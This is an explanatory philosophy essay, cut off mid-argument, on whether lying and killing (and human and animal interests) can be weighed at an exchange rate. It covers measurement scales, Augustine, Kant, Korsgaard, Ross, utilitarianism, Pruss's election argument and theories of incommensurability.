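# Can moral goods be traded off at an exchange rate? Lying, killing, and the weighing of human against animal interests

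## What would an exchange rate between lying and killing be?

A moral exchange rate is how much of one moral good or wrong would exactly balance one unit of another. For lying and killing, it would be the number of lies, perhaps very large, that would together be exactly as bad as one killing. Nearly everyone thinks that killing a person is worse than telling a lie, and if it is worse by a definite amount, such a number should exist. Philosophers disagree about whether it does. Some hold that every wrong has a weight and that the weights add up. Others hold that killing can be worse than lying without being worse by any particular amount.

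The same question arises between human and animal interests. According to Slate Star Codex's *A Series Of Unprincipled Exceptions* (2015), most people think animals matter less than humans but not infinitely less, which suggests a finite rate. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, points out that donors who choose to help one species over another often act on such a judgement without stating it.

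### Ranking and measuring

Saying that killing is worse than lying is an ordinal comparison, which only ranks the two. A cardinal comparison also gives the size of the gap between them. Everyday morality is mostly ordinal. The Effective Altruism Forum post *morality as coordination vs altruism* gives a typical ranking, from lying through stealing and killing up to torturing people to death, and leaves open where torture short of death belongs. Such a ranking doesn't show whether stealing is closer to lying or to killing.

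The psychologist Stevens (1946), in *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement*, classified scales by which changes to the numbers preserve the information they carry. An ordinal scale, such as the hardness of minerals, allows any change that keeps the order. An interval scale, such as Celsius temperature, has equal steps but an arbitrary zero, so it allows multiplying every reading by a constant and then adding another, as in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. A ratio scale, such as length, has a true zero and allows only multiplication, as in converting inches to feet. Stevens noted that it is meaningless to call one Celsius temperature twice another. For example, 20 is twice 10, but 20°C and 10°C are 68°F and 50°F.

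An exchange rate between lying and killing would be the ratio of their disvalues, or amounts of badness. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a lie has a disvalue of 10 and a killing has a disvalue of 1,000,000. The rate would then be 1,000,000 ÷ 10, or 100,000 lies to one killing. The units don't need a name, since only the ratio matters.

| Change to both numbers | Lie | Killing | Killing ÷ lie |
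|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 1,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Divide by 10 | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Add 50 | 60 | 1,000,050 | 16,667.5 |
| Square | 100 | 1,000,000,000,000 | 10,000,000,000 |

Squaring the values keeps killing ranked above lying but makes the rate 100,000 times larger, so the ranking alone doesn't give even an approximate rate.

Adding 50 moves the zero, but this matters less than the table suggests, because in ethics there is usually a natural place to put the zero, at an act that wrongs nobody, such as telling the truth. After the shift, telling the truth counts 50, and (1,000,050 − 50) ÷ (60 − 50) is still 100,000. In general, if K, L and T are the numbers for killing, lying and telling the truth, the rate is (K − T) ÷ (L − T). Changing every number from x to ax + b leaves the rate the same, because b cancels in the subtractions and a cancels in the division. So a rate does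 not strictly require a ratio scale, only an agreed baseline and a scale on which the sizes of differences are meaningful.

Some moral theories rank acts without measuring how much worse one is than another. In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) call a theory merely ordinal if it ranks murder as worse than lying but makes it meaningless to ask whether the gap between murder and lying is larger than the gap between lying and telling the truth. When a theory does give these gaps sizes, the sizes can come from how it treats risk. In their example, a utilitarian (someone for whom the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing) finds that saving one person for certain is exactly as good as a 50% chance of saving two. For that utilitarian, the step from saving nobody to saving one must be as large as the step from saving one to saving two.

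The same method can be applied to lying. Suppose that, on some theory, telling one lie for certain is as bad as taking a probability p of killing someone and otherwise doing nothing wrong. With the invented numbers, 10 = p × 1,000,000, so p is 1 in 100,000 and the exchange rate is 1/p, or 100,000 lies per killing. MacAskill and colleagues think that Kant's ethics has no such p. On Kant's view, murder is worse than lying, and lying is worse than failing to help someone in need, but no gamble between murder and failing to help is exactly as bad as lying. Theories that stay close to common intuition may have the same problem, since our intuitions about gambles sometimes violate expected utility theory, the standard account of choice under risk.

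A merely ordinal theory is still enough to decide between one lie and one killing. It falls short only when the number of lies differs from the number of killings.

### Which lie, and which killing

A single rate for lies makes about as much sense as a single price for vehicles, because lies range from praise for a bad dinner to false testimony that gets someone hanged. In California, ordinary perjury carries two, three or four years in prison, according to Justia's *CA Penal Code § 126* (2024). Perjury that gets an innocent person convicted and executed carries death or life without parole, according to FindLaw's *California Code, Penal Code*. Sentences are a poor guide to moral weight, since legislators also consider deterrence, but here they plainly treated the lie as seriously as the gravest killings.

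The two perjuries might use the same words and differ only in their effects, so any exchange rate depends on whether a lie's effects count as part of the lie. A utilitarian counts them. Humanist Perspectives' *Lying and Common Sense* gives the example of "I was home all night", which is harmless enough from a teenager to an anxious parent and grave from a murderer who needs an alibi. If effects count, a lie that gets a man hanged already includes a death, and its rate against killing is something like one to one. That is true but reveals little about lying. If effects do not count, only the deception remains, which on Kant's account is wrong because the liar interferes with another person's power to reason from true beliefs. People who wonder whether lies could ever add up to a killing usually have the deception alone in mind.

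The same article concludes from the fact that some lies are worse than others that all actions fall on one scale, but it gives too little argument for this step. The facts that one lie is worse than another and that a certain theft is worse than both are ordinal. Enough such facts would produce a single ranking of actions, but wouldn't show how much worse one action is than another.

The rate also depends on the kind of killing. A planned murder and a death caused by a careless driver are both killings, but hardly anyone weighs them equally. Committing a wrong also differs from failing to prevent one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) contrasts holding a baby's head under water until it drowns with seeing a baby face down in a puddle and doing nothing. Both babies die, but only the first adult has killed. If killing is worse than letting die, then a killing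 and a preventable death have different exchange rates against lies. The stock example in this debate makes the two rates easy to confuse, because it weighs a lie against a death that the liar would otherwise fail to prevent.

Another question is whether the thousandth lie is as bad as the first. For killings, many people find it plausible that the badness grows in proportion to the number. A contributor to AskPhilosophers, a site where philosophers answer questions from the public, reasons that if one murder causes an amount X of bad consequences, then n murders cause roughly n times X. The contributor adds that a Kantian can also agree that more murders are worse than fewer. But a Kantian who agrees to this need not accept that n murders are n times as bad as one.

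Proportion is more doubtful for lies. The philosopher Pruss (2023) imagines someone on the phone with a friend who is about to lie to a million YouTube followers. The caller has an argument that would change the friend's mind, but then sees a child drowning. The caller should typically save the child, and Pruss concludes that the badness of a lie does not grow in proportion to the size of its audience. This inference works with the invented numbers if a death counts about as much as a killing, because a million lies at 10 each would equal ten killings, and the caller should then stay on the phone. But a higher rate would also avoid that result. Anyone who thinks a death outweighs two million lies will save the child and have no reason to give up simple addition. The case therefore rules out combining a low rate with strict proportion, but either one could be kept without the other.

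The number of lies that would be as bad as one killing equals the ratio of a killing's disvalue to a lie's only if every lie adds the same amount. Suppose the first lie counts 10, each later lie counts half as much as the one before, and a killing counts 1,000,000. The killing is 100,000 times as bad as the first lie, but no number of lies balances it, because their total never exceeds 20.

### Bad outcomes and forbidden acts

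Two things can compare one way in one respect and another way in a different respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* therefore describes comparison as a three-place relation, in which A compares with B with respect to some consideration V. At least two considerations apply to lying and killing, and many arguments about exchange rates go wrong by mixing these considerations.

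An exchange rate between lying and killing could compare either the value of outcomes or the strength of constraints. The value of an outcome is how good or bad a state of the world is, whoever brought it about. Consequentialists, of whom utilitarians are the best known, hold that this is all that ultimately matters to whether an act is right. A constraint is a moral rule against doing something, such as killing, even when doing it would produce a better outcome. Philosophers who accept constraints as basic are called deontologists. In *Deontology*, McNaughton and Rawling give rules against lying, killing innocent people and torture as the standard examples of constraints.

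They also describe a case that separates the two considerations. Someone can stop another person from killing two innocent people only by killing one innocent person. Since there are killings on both sides and each is as bad an outcome as any other, the exchange rate is one to one, and two killings are worse than one. A simple consequentialist will therefore kill the one, other things being equal, but a deontologist with an absolute constraint against killing will refuse, knowing that more killings will happen as a result. If a known rate of one to one does not settle what a person may do, a rate between lies and killings would not settle it either.

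Someone can therefore consistently accept an exchange rate for judging outcomes but reject it for deciding how to act. A person might think that a world with 100,000 more lies is exactly as bad as a world with one more killing, and also think that nobody may kill to prevent lies, no matter how many.

Few deontologists now treat every constraint as absolute. Kant did hold that one may not lie even to prevent a murder, and Catholic theologians have traditionally held that one may never intentionally kill an innocent person. Others let a constraint give way when enough is at stake. Rawling's *Deontology* calls a rule that holds only up to a certain point a "threshold constraint". Such a threshold need not be an exchange rate between outcomes. Suppose someone thinks that one may kill an innocent person only if this saves at least 1,000 others. The 1,000 is what it takes to lift the prohibition,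 and this person may still think that one killing is no worse an outcome than one death.

Some deontologists also weigh duties without numbers. As McNaughton and Rawling explain, W. D. Ross held that duties such as keeping promises and not harming people can conflict, and that one must then use judgement to weigh them against each other, with no higher rule to govern the weighing. It is hard to say whether such judgement relies on a hidden exchange rate.

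### The possible answers

Suppose we have settled which lie and which killing to compare, whether to include their effects, and whether the comparison concerns outcomes or constraints. We can then weigh one killing against one lie, then two lies, and so on.

Some number of lies may be as bad as one killing. The exchange rate would then be finite, though it could be enormous, such as ten trillion lies to one killing. Classical utilitarians accept a finite rate for lies that cause some unhappiness, provided that the unhappiness adds up. On their view, a lie that causes no unhappiness counts for nothing, so no number of such lies would be as bad as a killing.

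The exchange rate may instead be only rough. Perhaps 100 lies are clearly less bad than one killing and a billion are clearly worse, but across a wide range in between, neither the lies nor the killing is worse. This is different from being exactly equal. If 100,000 lies were exactly as bad as one killing, 100,001 would have to be worse, and it seems odd that one more lie should make that difference. Derek Parfit and James Griffin both argued that two things can be "roughly equal" in this way, according to the encyclopedia's entry on incommensurable values. A rough rate would still settle cases outside that range, which include a large share of the choices people actually face.

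Or perhaps no number of lies is as bad as one killing. Griffin calls this "trumping", meaning that any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of the other. Other philosophers call it lexical priority. Numbers can still represent this kind of priority. In the example where each lie counts half as much as the last, each lie and the killing have exact disvalues, and the killing still outweighs any quantity of lies.

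Finally, one killing and a large enough number of lies may be incomparable, meaning that neither is worse, they are not equal, and they do not stand in any looser positive relation such as rough equality. This is hard to believe of one killing and one lie, which nearly everybody can rank, but easier to believe of one killing and several million lies. Incomparability is a stronger claim than ignorance. Someone who has no idea how many lies would be worse than a killing can still think that some number would be, and a person who calls the two incomparable denies this. Writers use "incommensurable" for more than one of these answers, so the word alone does not show which one a writer holds.

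## May one lie to save a life, and what rate does each answer imply?

In the standard test case, a would-be killer asks the speaker where his intended victim is hiding, and a false answer would save the victim's life. The choice is between lying and failing to prevent a death, not between lying and killing.

### Lies that no life can buy

Augustine, a major influence on Western Christian ethics, considered the case around 395 in *De Mendacio*, or *On Lying*. He acknowledges that God rewarded the Egyptian midwives who lied to save Hebrew infants, and that common sense favours lying to protect a man who has taken refuge in one's house. He answers with a verse of scripture, that the mouth that lies kills the soul. A murderer kills only the body. A person who lies to save someone therefore gives up his own eternal life to preserve another's temporal one. This is to love one's neighbour more than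 oneself, which goes beyond the commandment to love him as oneself. He concludes that a Christian should give up his temporal life for a neighbour's eternal life, but never his eternal life for a neighbour's temporal one.

On this argument no number of lives balances a lie, since a thousand temporal lives are still temporal. Avoiding the lie has lexical priority over saving lives. This won't persuade anyone who doubts that a lie costs the liar eternal life, but Augustine has another argument that relies less on that belief. If saving a life excuses a lie, he asks, why not theft or adultery? He imagines a man who brings a noose and threatens to hang himself unless someone sleeps with him. Nobody thinks that the other person has to agree. The example shows that saving a life can't justify just anything. It is weaker as an argument about lying, because lying to a murderer seems a very small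 sacrifice compared with giving in to the man with the noose.

Ranking eternal goods above temporal ones also gives no answer when both sides of the trade are eternal, as when a lie might bring someone to the true faith. Augustine still rejects the lie, but for a different reason. People come to the faith by trusting those who teach it, and nobody can rely on a teacher who thinks that lies are sometimes right. This argument appeals to the effects of lying, which a utilitarian could weigh.

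Augustine could consider murder far worse than lying and still refuse to lie to prevent a murder, because he thought one's own light sin matters more than a grave sin that someone else commits. He sorted lies into eight kinds by gravity, with false religious teaching as the worst and the lie that saves a man from death as the second lightest. He also wrote that murder is a greater sin than theft, but that it is worse to steal than to be murdered.

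Someone who refuses to lie can sometimes still protect the man in hiding. Augustine praises Firmus, a bishop of Thagaste, who told the emperor's officers that he would neither lie nor betray the man he was hiding. They tortured him, and the emperor was so impressed that he pardoned the fugitive. Augustine saw that silence can also give a man away if the question is whether he is in a particular house. In that case he advised saying that one knows where the man is and will never tell.

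John Henry Newman, the English theologian who converted from Anglicanism to Catholicism, made a more extreme claim in *The Social State of Catholic Countries*, a lecture of 1850. He replied to the complaint that Catholic countries lagged behind Protestant ones in civilisation by saying that the Church cares about souls, and would rather save the soul of one bandit in Calabria than run a hundred railway lines through Italy. According to Newman, the Church holds that it is better for many millions of people to starve to death in agony than for one soul to "tell one wilful untruth, though it harmed no one".

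Newman calls the affairs of the world and those of the soul "simply incommensurate", but he still ranks them. He goes further than Augustine with less support. The lie he has in mind is a venial sin, which does not cost the sinner salvation, so he cannot appeal to the loss of eternal life. He must claim that any sin is worse than any amount of suffering. But he compares the lie with starvation only as "temporal affliction", and murder is itself a sin. His ranking therefore makes a lie worse than any number of deaths, but it does not show that a lie is worse than a single killing.

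Newman was less severe when he discussed actual cases. In a later note, *Lying and Equivocation*, he wrote that he could imagine thinking it "allowable in extreme cases" to lie. The note records a long tradition, dating to the Greek Fathers of the early church, on which an untruth told for a "just cause" is not a lie, much as an executioner's killing is not murder. Alphonsus Liguori's version included a rate. Citing Thomas Aquinas, he held that a speaker whose words have both a good and a bad effect may intend the good one and merely permit the bad one, provided that the good is equal in value to the bad. Newman inferred that the cause must be very great, since lying does society great harm.

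Newman's main worry about exceptions is that people have to decide for themselves which untruths are not lies, because nobody has defined these as the law defines which killings are not murder. People may then slide from permissible untruths to others. This worry depends little on how bad a lie is, so a person could accept it as a reason for a strict rule while thinking that most lies are trivial.

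A writer in Public Discourse, an online journal of ethics and politics, defends the Dutch householders who told the Gestapo that they were hiding no Jews. The writer defines a lie as an unjustified falsehood, just as murder is an unjustified killing, and concludes that lying is always wrong but the householders did not lie. This keeps the absolute rule and avoids its worst consequence. But the definition still requires weighing, and it provides no way to decide how much good a falsehood must do to be justified.

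### The murderer at the door

Kant defended the strict view without appealing to heaven or hell. The French writer Benjamin Constant had objected that an unconditional duty to tell the truth would make society impossible, and gave the example of a murderer who asks whether his intended victim is in the house. Constant thought that people owe the truth only to those with a right to it, and that nobody has a right to a truth that injures others. In *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (1797), Kant replies that truth is not a possession that one person can have a right to and another lack. People who cannot avoid answering owe truthfulness to everyone, because contracts, and the rights based on them, depend on people believing each other's statements. A householder who lies to the murderer does not wrong him, but does wrong mankind in general by helping to make statements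 worthless.

Kant also argues about who is responsible for bad luck. Suppose the householder says the friend has gone out, and the friend really has slipped out unnoticed, so the murderer leaves, meets him in the street and kills him. Kant holds the liar answerable for the death, even in law, while someone who told the truth answers for nothing that follows. The argument would fail as a prediction of which answer is safer, because telling a murderer where to find his victim nearly always makes the murder more likely.

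Kant does not share Augustine's infinite rate, because he does not weigh the lie against the death at all. Augustine compares the two losses and finds one greater, whereas for Kant truthfulness is "a sacred unconditional command of reason", however many lives are at stake. Kant does say that the wrong in a well-meant lie is "much worse" than an injustice to an individual. Taken literally, this might make even a harmless lie worse than a murder, which would contradict the ranking that MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord attribute to him. But his reason is that a single injustice need not come from any principle, whereas the benevolent liar makes a principle of allowing exceptions. Someone who murdered on principle would presumably be at least as bad as the liar in this respect.

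Kant allows exceptions to other duties, including the duty not to use violence, so many readers think he went too far in allowing none for lying. A recent defence of his strictness takes those exceptions as evidence that lying is a special case. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant treats lying as a wrong against oneself, and the worst lies are those that people tell themselves about their own motives. Such people cannot act reliably on principle, because they no longer know which principle they are acting on. Kant also thought that people judge their own motives badly, so a householder cannot safely assume that a lie spoken aloud is harmless because she is honest with herself. On this defence, a lie does not belong among the things to be weighed, because it damages the honesty with oneself that any fair weighing needs.

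The argument's step from deceiving oneself to deceiving others is weak. The householders who lied to the Gestapo seem to have known exactly what they were doing and why, so it is hard to say what they were hiding from themselves.

### Korsgaard's two answers

Christine Korsgaard (1986), in *The Right to Lie*, argues that two of Kant's formulas for the basic moral principle, which he thought equivalent, lead to different conclusions about lying to the murderer.

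Under the Formula of Universal Law, people may act only on a policy that everyone could follow. Korsgaard takes this to mean that the policy must still achieve its purpose when everyone adopts it. Most lies fail this test. If everyone who needed cash falsely promised to repay it, lenders would stop believing them. But the murderer at the door normally conceals his purpose and assumes that the householder doesn't know he is a murderer. Even if everyone lied to murderers, he would still expect a true answer, so the lie would still work and therefore passes the test, or at least escapes it. If he announces his purpose, this argument no longer applies. Korsgaard thinks that the householder should then refuse to answer, and may lie only if he forces an answer out of her.

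The Formula of Humanity is stricter. It rules out treating anyone merely as a means, and Korsgaard's test for this is whether the other person could possibly agree to the treatment. Nobody can agree to a deception while it is working, because a person who knows about it isn't deceived. So this formula rules out every lie, including lies to murderers.

Korsgaard keeps both formulas, treating Humanity as the ideal for ordinary life and Universal Law as a minimum that holds even in the worst circumstances. When living up to the ideal would make someone a tool of evil, that person may fall back on the minimum. The householder may then lie, and her duty to help others and her self-respect give her reason to do so.

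The number of lives at stake matters very little to this argument. It permits lying to the murderer because he is being deceitful himself, and Korsgaard accepts that the same reasoning applies to deceivers who mean well. In her example, a philanthropist pretends to conduct a survey so that he can find suitable people to give money to. Her argument does not forbid someone who sees through him from lying to get the money, although no life is at stake and she thinks it would be better to tell him he has been found out.

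The reverse case is harder for Korsgaard. Suppose an honest pharmacist will give a drug only to patients with a prescription, and a lie would get it for a dying stranger. The pharmacist has deceived nobody, and if everyone lied in this way, pharmacists would stop believing the lie. Under Korsgaard's argument, this lie seems to be forbidden whether it would save one life or fifty. Many people who would lie to the murderer would also lie to the pharmacist, so her account cannot fully explain why lies to save lives seem right.

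She considers the obvious alternative, that ordinary rules give way once the consequences of keeping them are "very bad". This is a loose version of a threshold view. She objects that it leaves people to work out for themselves how bad is bad enough, and that if very bad consequences justify breaking a rule, it is unclear why slightly bad ones don't.

Korsgaard also notes that Kant thought lying worse in itself than using force, because a lie interferes more directly with another person's reason. On this view, it would be better to knock the murderer down than to lie to him. Newman thought Samuel Johnson would really have done this, though Johnson had said he would lie. Few people now would think a lie worse than a punch, so even the order of wrongs is less settled than comparing lying with killing suggests.

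### A promise worth more than one unit

W. D. Ross, a British philosopher writing in 1930, thought that common sense was right to allow some lies and right not to judge them by results alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *William David Ross* (2010) calls the "prima facie duty" the most innovative part of his theory. A prima facie duty is a consideration that makes an act one's duty unless a weightier consideration opposes it. One example is the duty to keep promises, which Ross thought included truthfulness because people who enter a conversation implicitly promise not to lie.

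In *What Makes Right Acts Right?*, Ross points out that ordinary people who keep a promise are usually thinking about having made it, and hardly at all about the total consequences. An encyclopedia entry, *Ross, William David (1877–1971)*, retells his test case as a story about harvests. Ted has promised to help Ed bring in his crops, which would produce 1,000 units of good. He then learns that he could produce 1,001 by helping Belinda, whom he has promised nothing. If the right act is always the one that does the most good, Ted must break his promise. Ross thinks common sense disagrees, though he allows that a much larger difference would justify breaking the promise.

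Judgements like these put bounds on what the promise is worth. If Ted should keep it when Belinda would gain 1,001 units, it is worth more than one unit. If he should break it when she would gain 5,000, it is worth less than 4,000. More cases might narrow the range, but Ross did not expect them to produce a formula. A promise's weight varies with the circumstances, including whether it was casual or solemn. He thought a careful person could reach only a probable opinion about which duty was weightier in a given case.

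Ross stipulated that the other consequences of the two acts were equal, so his opponents cannot object that a broken promise damages trust. A better reply is that breaking a promise is bad in itself and belongs in the total. If it counts as minus 2, helping Belinda produces only 999 units of good and Ted should keep his word, which agrees with common sense. However, this reply requires an exchange rate between broken promises and harvests, and so far the only reason for choosing 2 is that it gives the right answer.

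Ross's view plainly allows a lie when a man's life depends on it, because the life matters so much more than the lie. The view doesn't set how many lies would be too many, and a number that seemed right in one case might be wrong in the next.

### Letting the effects decide

A utilitarian also lies to the murderer, and can say in principle how many lies the life would be worth. Kant's point that lies make everyone's word less reliable still counts, but as a harm of a certain size. One false answer to a murderer hardly affects trust, while a habit of lying or a lie by a judge does more damage. If a death deprives the victim of 40 more years of good life, or 14,600 days, and a certain kind of lie takes a tenth of a day's happiness from the person who hears it, the rate is 146,000 of those lies to one death.

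Korsgaard repeats the philosopher Bernard Williams's objection that, on such a view, any act, however mean or savage, could be the best choice, and regretting it would then be irrational. This doesn't seem much of a loss in the murderer's case, but it is more worrying when the aim of saving lives would permit lying on a very large scale.

### Lying to an electorate

Alexander Pruss argues against lying to save lives. Suppose people may lie when they reasonably think it practically necessary for saving several innocent lives. In a typical national election, at least one serious candidate reasonably thinks that winning is practically necessary for this, since better medical care or lower suicide rates among tens of millions of people would save many lives. That candidate may then lie to win. But candidates may not lie to win, except perhaps in unusual cases, such as when an opponent has genocidal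 policies. Pruss concludes that the original permission must be wrong.

Pruss then offers a reply on behalf of those who would lie to the murderer. Perhaps one may tell one lie to save a life, but not a thousand lies to save a life, or one lie for a 0.1% chance of saving a life. Let c be the badness of a lie and L the value of a life. A thousand lies for one life are wrong if L is less than 1,000c. If chances count in proportion, one lie for a 0.1% chance is wrong if 0.001L is less than c, which is the same condition. Since the reply permits one lie for one life, L must also be greater than c. The reply therefore puts the exchange rate between 1 and 1,000 lies to a life.

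The next step is to count a lie to a crowd as one lie to each person in it. A candidate who lies to everyone in a country of 50 million people then tells 50 million lies. If the candidate's health policy would save 5,000 people, that is 10,000 lies for each life, at least ten times too many. Pruss thinks the winner of a typical election would be unlikely to save more than 0.1% of the population, which is 50,000 people in this example, so the reply would forbid most campaign lies. It would not forbid all of them, because some candidates, as Pruss mentions, believe that abortion kills innocent people, and they might reasonably put the number of lives at stake well above 50,000.

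The result depends heavily on the rate. At 100,000 lies to a life, 50 million lies would be only as bad as 500 deaths, so the candidate who could save 5,000 people should go ahead. These figures assume that the lie decides the election. If it had a 5% chance of doing so, it would save an expected 250 lives, or one for every 200,000 lies, and would be wrong even at 100,000 lies to a life.

Pruss isn't sure about the reply, because the caller should save a drowning child even though a friend will then lie to a million followers. If each listener counts as one lie, a death must be worse than a million lies. But then 50 deaths would be worse than 50 million lies, and almost any serious candidate would be permitted to lie. No single rate gives the intuitive answer in both cases.

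Pruss gives up proportion, which resolves the case of the child but makes the election case harder. If a lie to 50 million people is only somewhat worse than a lie to one, a candidate could easily justify it by the lives it would save, and the original argument is as strong as before.

A better solution is to distinguish comparing outcomes from choosing how to act. The caller compares two bad outcomes, a friend's lie and a child's death, while the candidate is deciding whether to tell a lie. An exchange rate between outcomes need not apply to one's own acts, so someone could think that a million lies by other people matter less than one death and still be very reluctant to lie themselves, as Augustine was.

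Korsgaard's account explains differently why the candidate seems worse than the householder. Voters, unlike the murderer, have deceived nobody, and the decision is theirs to make. A candidate who lies to them takes that decision from them, whether the policy would save five people or 60,000. If this is right, Pruss's opening premise is too broad, and the murderer case shows only that one may lie to murderers. The problem, again, is that many people would deceive the honest pharmacist to save a life.

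Augustine, Ross and the utilitarian could all agree that murder is usually worse than a lie. Yet Augustine would not lie to save any number of lives, while a utilitarian using the figures above would tell nearly 146,000 lies to save one life. Pruss's reply puts the limit somewhere below a thousand, and Ross's answer would depend on the particular lies.

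## What does it mean to say that moral goods are incommensurable?

Newman could call worldly and spiritual affairs incommensurate and still rank them, because some senses of "incommensurable" leave a ranking intact.

### What the word can mean

In its oldest sense, "incommensurable" means having no common measure. Ruth Chang, in *Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion*, traces this sense to the Pythagoreans, who discovered that no unit of length fits exactly into both the side and the diagonal of a square. The diagonal is still longer than the side. Likewise, killing may be worse than lying even if no number expresses how many times worse it is.

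People can have some idea of how much better or worse one thing is than another without having units to measure the difference. Chang points out that achieving a lifetime goal adds far more to a life than a gourmet meal does, though it's hard to believe that it adds 6.4 times as much. Similarly, someone could think that killing is much worse than lying, and that stealing a pen is only a little worse than lying, without thinking that either difference can be expressed as a number.

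Other philosophers use the word for things that cannot be ranked against each other. Joseph Raz called two things incommensurable if neither is better and they are not equally good, according to an older version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry. One killing and a government's campaign of a million lies might be an example, if neither is worse and they are not equally bad. The June 2025 revision of the entry also uses the word only for this case. One lie and one killing can be incommensurable in Chang's sense but not in this one, because the killing is worse.

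Below, "incommensurable" means lacking a common scale, as in Chang, while "incomparable" still means standing in no positive relation of value. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two things are related, whereas a negative one, such as "not worse than", only rules out a relation between them.

Griffin used "incommensurable" for two patterns that can occur even when everything has an exact value. One is trumping, where a single killing would be worse than all the lies ever told. The other is "discontinuity", which begins only once there is enough of something. For example, enough killings might be worse than any number of lies, although one killing would not be. It might also be that once people have told enough lies, one more killing would be worse than any number of further lies.

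Invented numbers can illustrate both kinds of discontinuity. Suppose the badness of a killing is 1,000,000, that of the first lie is 10, and each later lie is 0.0002% less bad than the one before. The total badness of any number of lies then stays below 5,000,000. About 112,000 lies are as bad as one killing and about 805,000 are as bad as four, but no number of lies is as bad as five. After the first 805,000 lies, all further lies together are less bad than one killing. Killing and lying share a single scale in this example, so Griffin's discontinuity is not evidence that two things lack a common scale.

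### The lawyer and the clarinettist

The main argument that some things are neither better, worse nor equal starts from an example of Raz's. Someone has to choose between a successful career as a lawyer and an equally successful one as a clarinettist, and neither career seems better. If the two were exactly equal, a slightly better version of the legal career, say with $1,000 more in salary, would be better than the musical career. That doesn't seem right. Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, calls this the Small-Improvement Argument. Applied to Raz's example, it has these steps:

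1. The legal career is neither better nor worse than the musical one.
2. The improved legal career is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is not better than the musical one.
4. If the original careers were equally good, anything better than one would be better than the other. By step 2, the improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3. So the careers are not equally good.

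Steps 1 and 4 together imply that none of the three usual relations holds. Every step must compare the careers in the same respect, such as how good each is as a career. Otherwise the extra money might count in step 2 but not in step 3.

The same argument applies to one killing and a campaign of a million lies, counting only the deceptions and not the harm they do. Suppose someone judges, on reflection, that neither is worse. One more lie would make the campaign worse, but it doesn't seem to make the campaign worse than the killing. If it doesn't, the killing and the original campaign were not equally bad.

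Adding one lie to a million is a poor test, however, because the difference may be too small to notice. If a lorry and a heap of sand weighed exactly the same, one more grain would make the sand heavier, but nobody would notice. Chang's *Hard Choices* uses the example of choosing between lemon sorbet and apple pie, where the improvement is a dollop of whipped cream on the pie. Chang says that if one dollop is too little to notice, we should add a second and some cinnamon. We should likewise add 100,000 lies to the campaign. If a million lies were exactly as bad as the killing, 1.1 million would be worse by a tenth of a killing. Yet someone who could not say which was worse at a million lies is unlikely to find the answer obvious at 1.1 million, or even at two million.

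Chang also gives an abstract version that does not depend on judging any particular pair. A single lie is less bad than a killing. Suppose that some huge number of lies is worse than the killing, and that adding two lies can never change the total from less bad than the killing to worse. If N lies were exactly as bad as the killing, N − 1 would be less bad and N + 1 would be worse, which contradicts the second assumption. So no number of lies is exactly as bad as the killing, and some number between those that are less bad and those that are worse must be neither less bad, worse, nor equally bad.

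A believer in exact rates can reject the assumption about two lies. If a lie counts 10 and a killing 1,000,000, then 99,999 lies count 999,990 and 100,001 lies count 1,000,010. The two extra lies take the campaign from very slightly less bad than the killing to very slightly worse, which is no stranger than two grains of sand tipping a balance. The version of the argument with 100,000 extra lies is therefore more persuasive than the abstract one.

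### An exact rate that nobody knows

One explanation is that an exact rate exists but we don't know it. On this view, step 1 or step 3 of the argument is false, and we accept both only because we can't tell which is worse.

Chang replies with cases where there seems to be nothing left to know. Someone tastes a cup of coffee and one of jasmine tea and finds that neither tastes better to them. A slightly more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. A person's own judgement largely settles what tastes better to them, so it is hard to believe there is a hidden answer. *Hard Choices* makes the same point about which hurts more, a week of severe pain or a year of moderate headache.

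This shows at most that ignorance does not explain every case. A person's own judgement does not settle how bad a million lies are, so Chang needs another argument for moral comparisons. She imagines an appointments committee that has read everything two philosophers have written, taken advice from around the world, and concluded that neither has shown more talent. The members have positive evidence that neither candidate is better, not just uncertainty about which one is. Anyone who thinks they are wrong must explain why careful people keep making this mistake.

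Ignorance is a more plausible explanation in the case of lying and killing than in Chang's own examples. The committee has compared philosophers before, but hardly anyone has had to weigh a killing against a million lies. People who say that neither is worse may have no view and mistake this for a judgement. But the unknown fact would be a strange one, because we could know who told each lie, who believed it and how the victim died, and still not know the exchange rate.

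Some philosophers reject the small-improvement argument because of how comparative words work. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl argue that language does not allow incommensurability in the encyclopedia's sense. One way to argue this is to treat it as a logical truth that one of any two things is at least as good as the other. If so, either no number of lies is as bad as a killing or some smallest number is, whether or not anyone can find it.

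### When "worse" is vague

Another explanation is that the word "worse" is vague, as "bald" is. For some men it is neither true nor false that they are bald, and counting their hairs would not settle the matter. John Broome, in *Incommensurateness Is Vagueness*, argues that vagueness of this kind explains all apparent failures of ranking.

Broome relies on a theory of vagueness called supervaluation. A vague word has many acceptable precise meanings, called sharpenings, and a statement is definitely true only if it is true on every sharpening. Suppose each sharpening of "worse" sets its own exact rate, somewhere between 10,000 and 10 million lies per killing. At one million lies the sharpenings disagree, so it is indeterminate whether the campaign is worse than the killing. But every sharpening sets some exact rate, so it is definitely true that an exact rate exists, although no number is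 definitely that rate. Step 1 of the small-improvement argument is then not definitely true, so the argument doesn't show that the three usual relations all fail.

Broome once argued that vagueness leaves no room for anything else. His argument depended on what he calls the collapsing principle. For the relation "worse than", the principle is that if X is definitely not worse than Y, but it is not definite that Y is not worse than X, then Y is definitely worse than X. The rationale is that Y has some claim to be the worse one and X has none.

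Suppose that, for some range of campaigns, it is definite that neither the campaign nor the killing is worse and that they are not equally bad. Broome calls this "hard" incommensurateness, and calls the kind that is only vagueness "soft". As we add lies, the campaign eventually becomes definitely worse than the killing. Since "worse" is vague, there should be borderline campaigns just before this point. In these cases the killing is definitely not worse, but it is indefinite whether the campaign is. The collapsing principle then implies that the campaign is definitely worse, so it is not borderline after all. Therefore, if "worse" has borderline cases, there can be no hard range.

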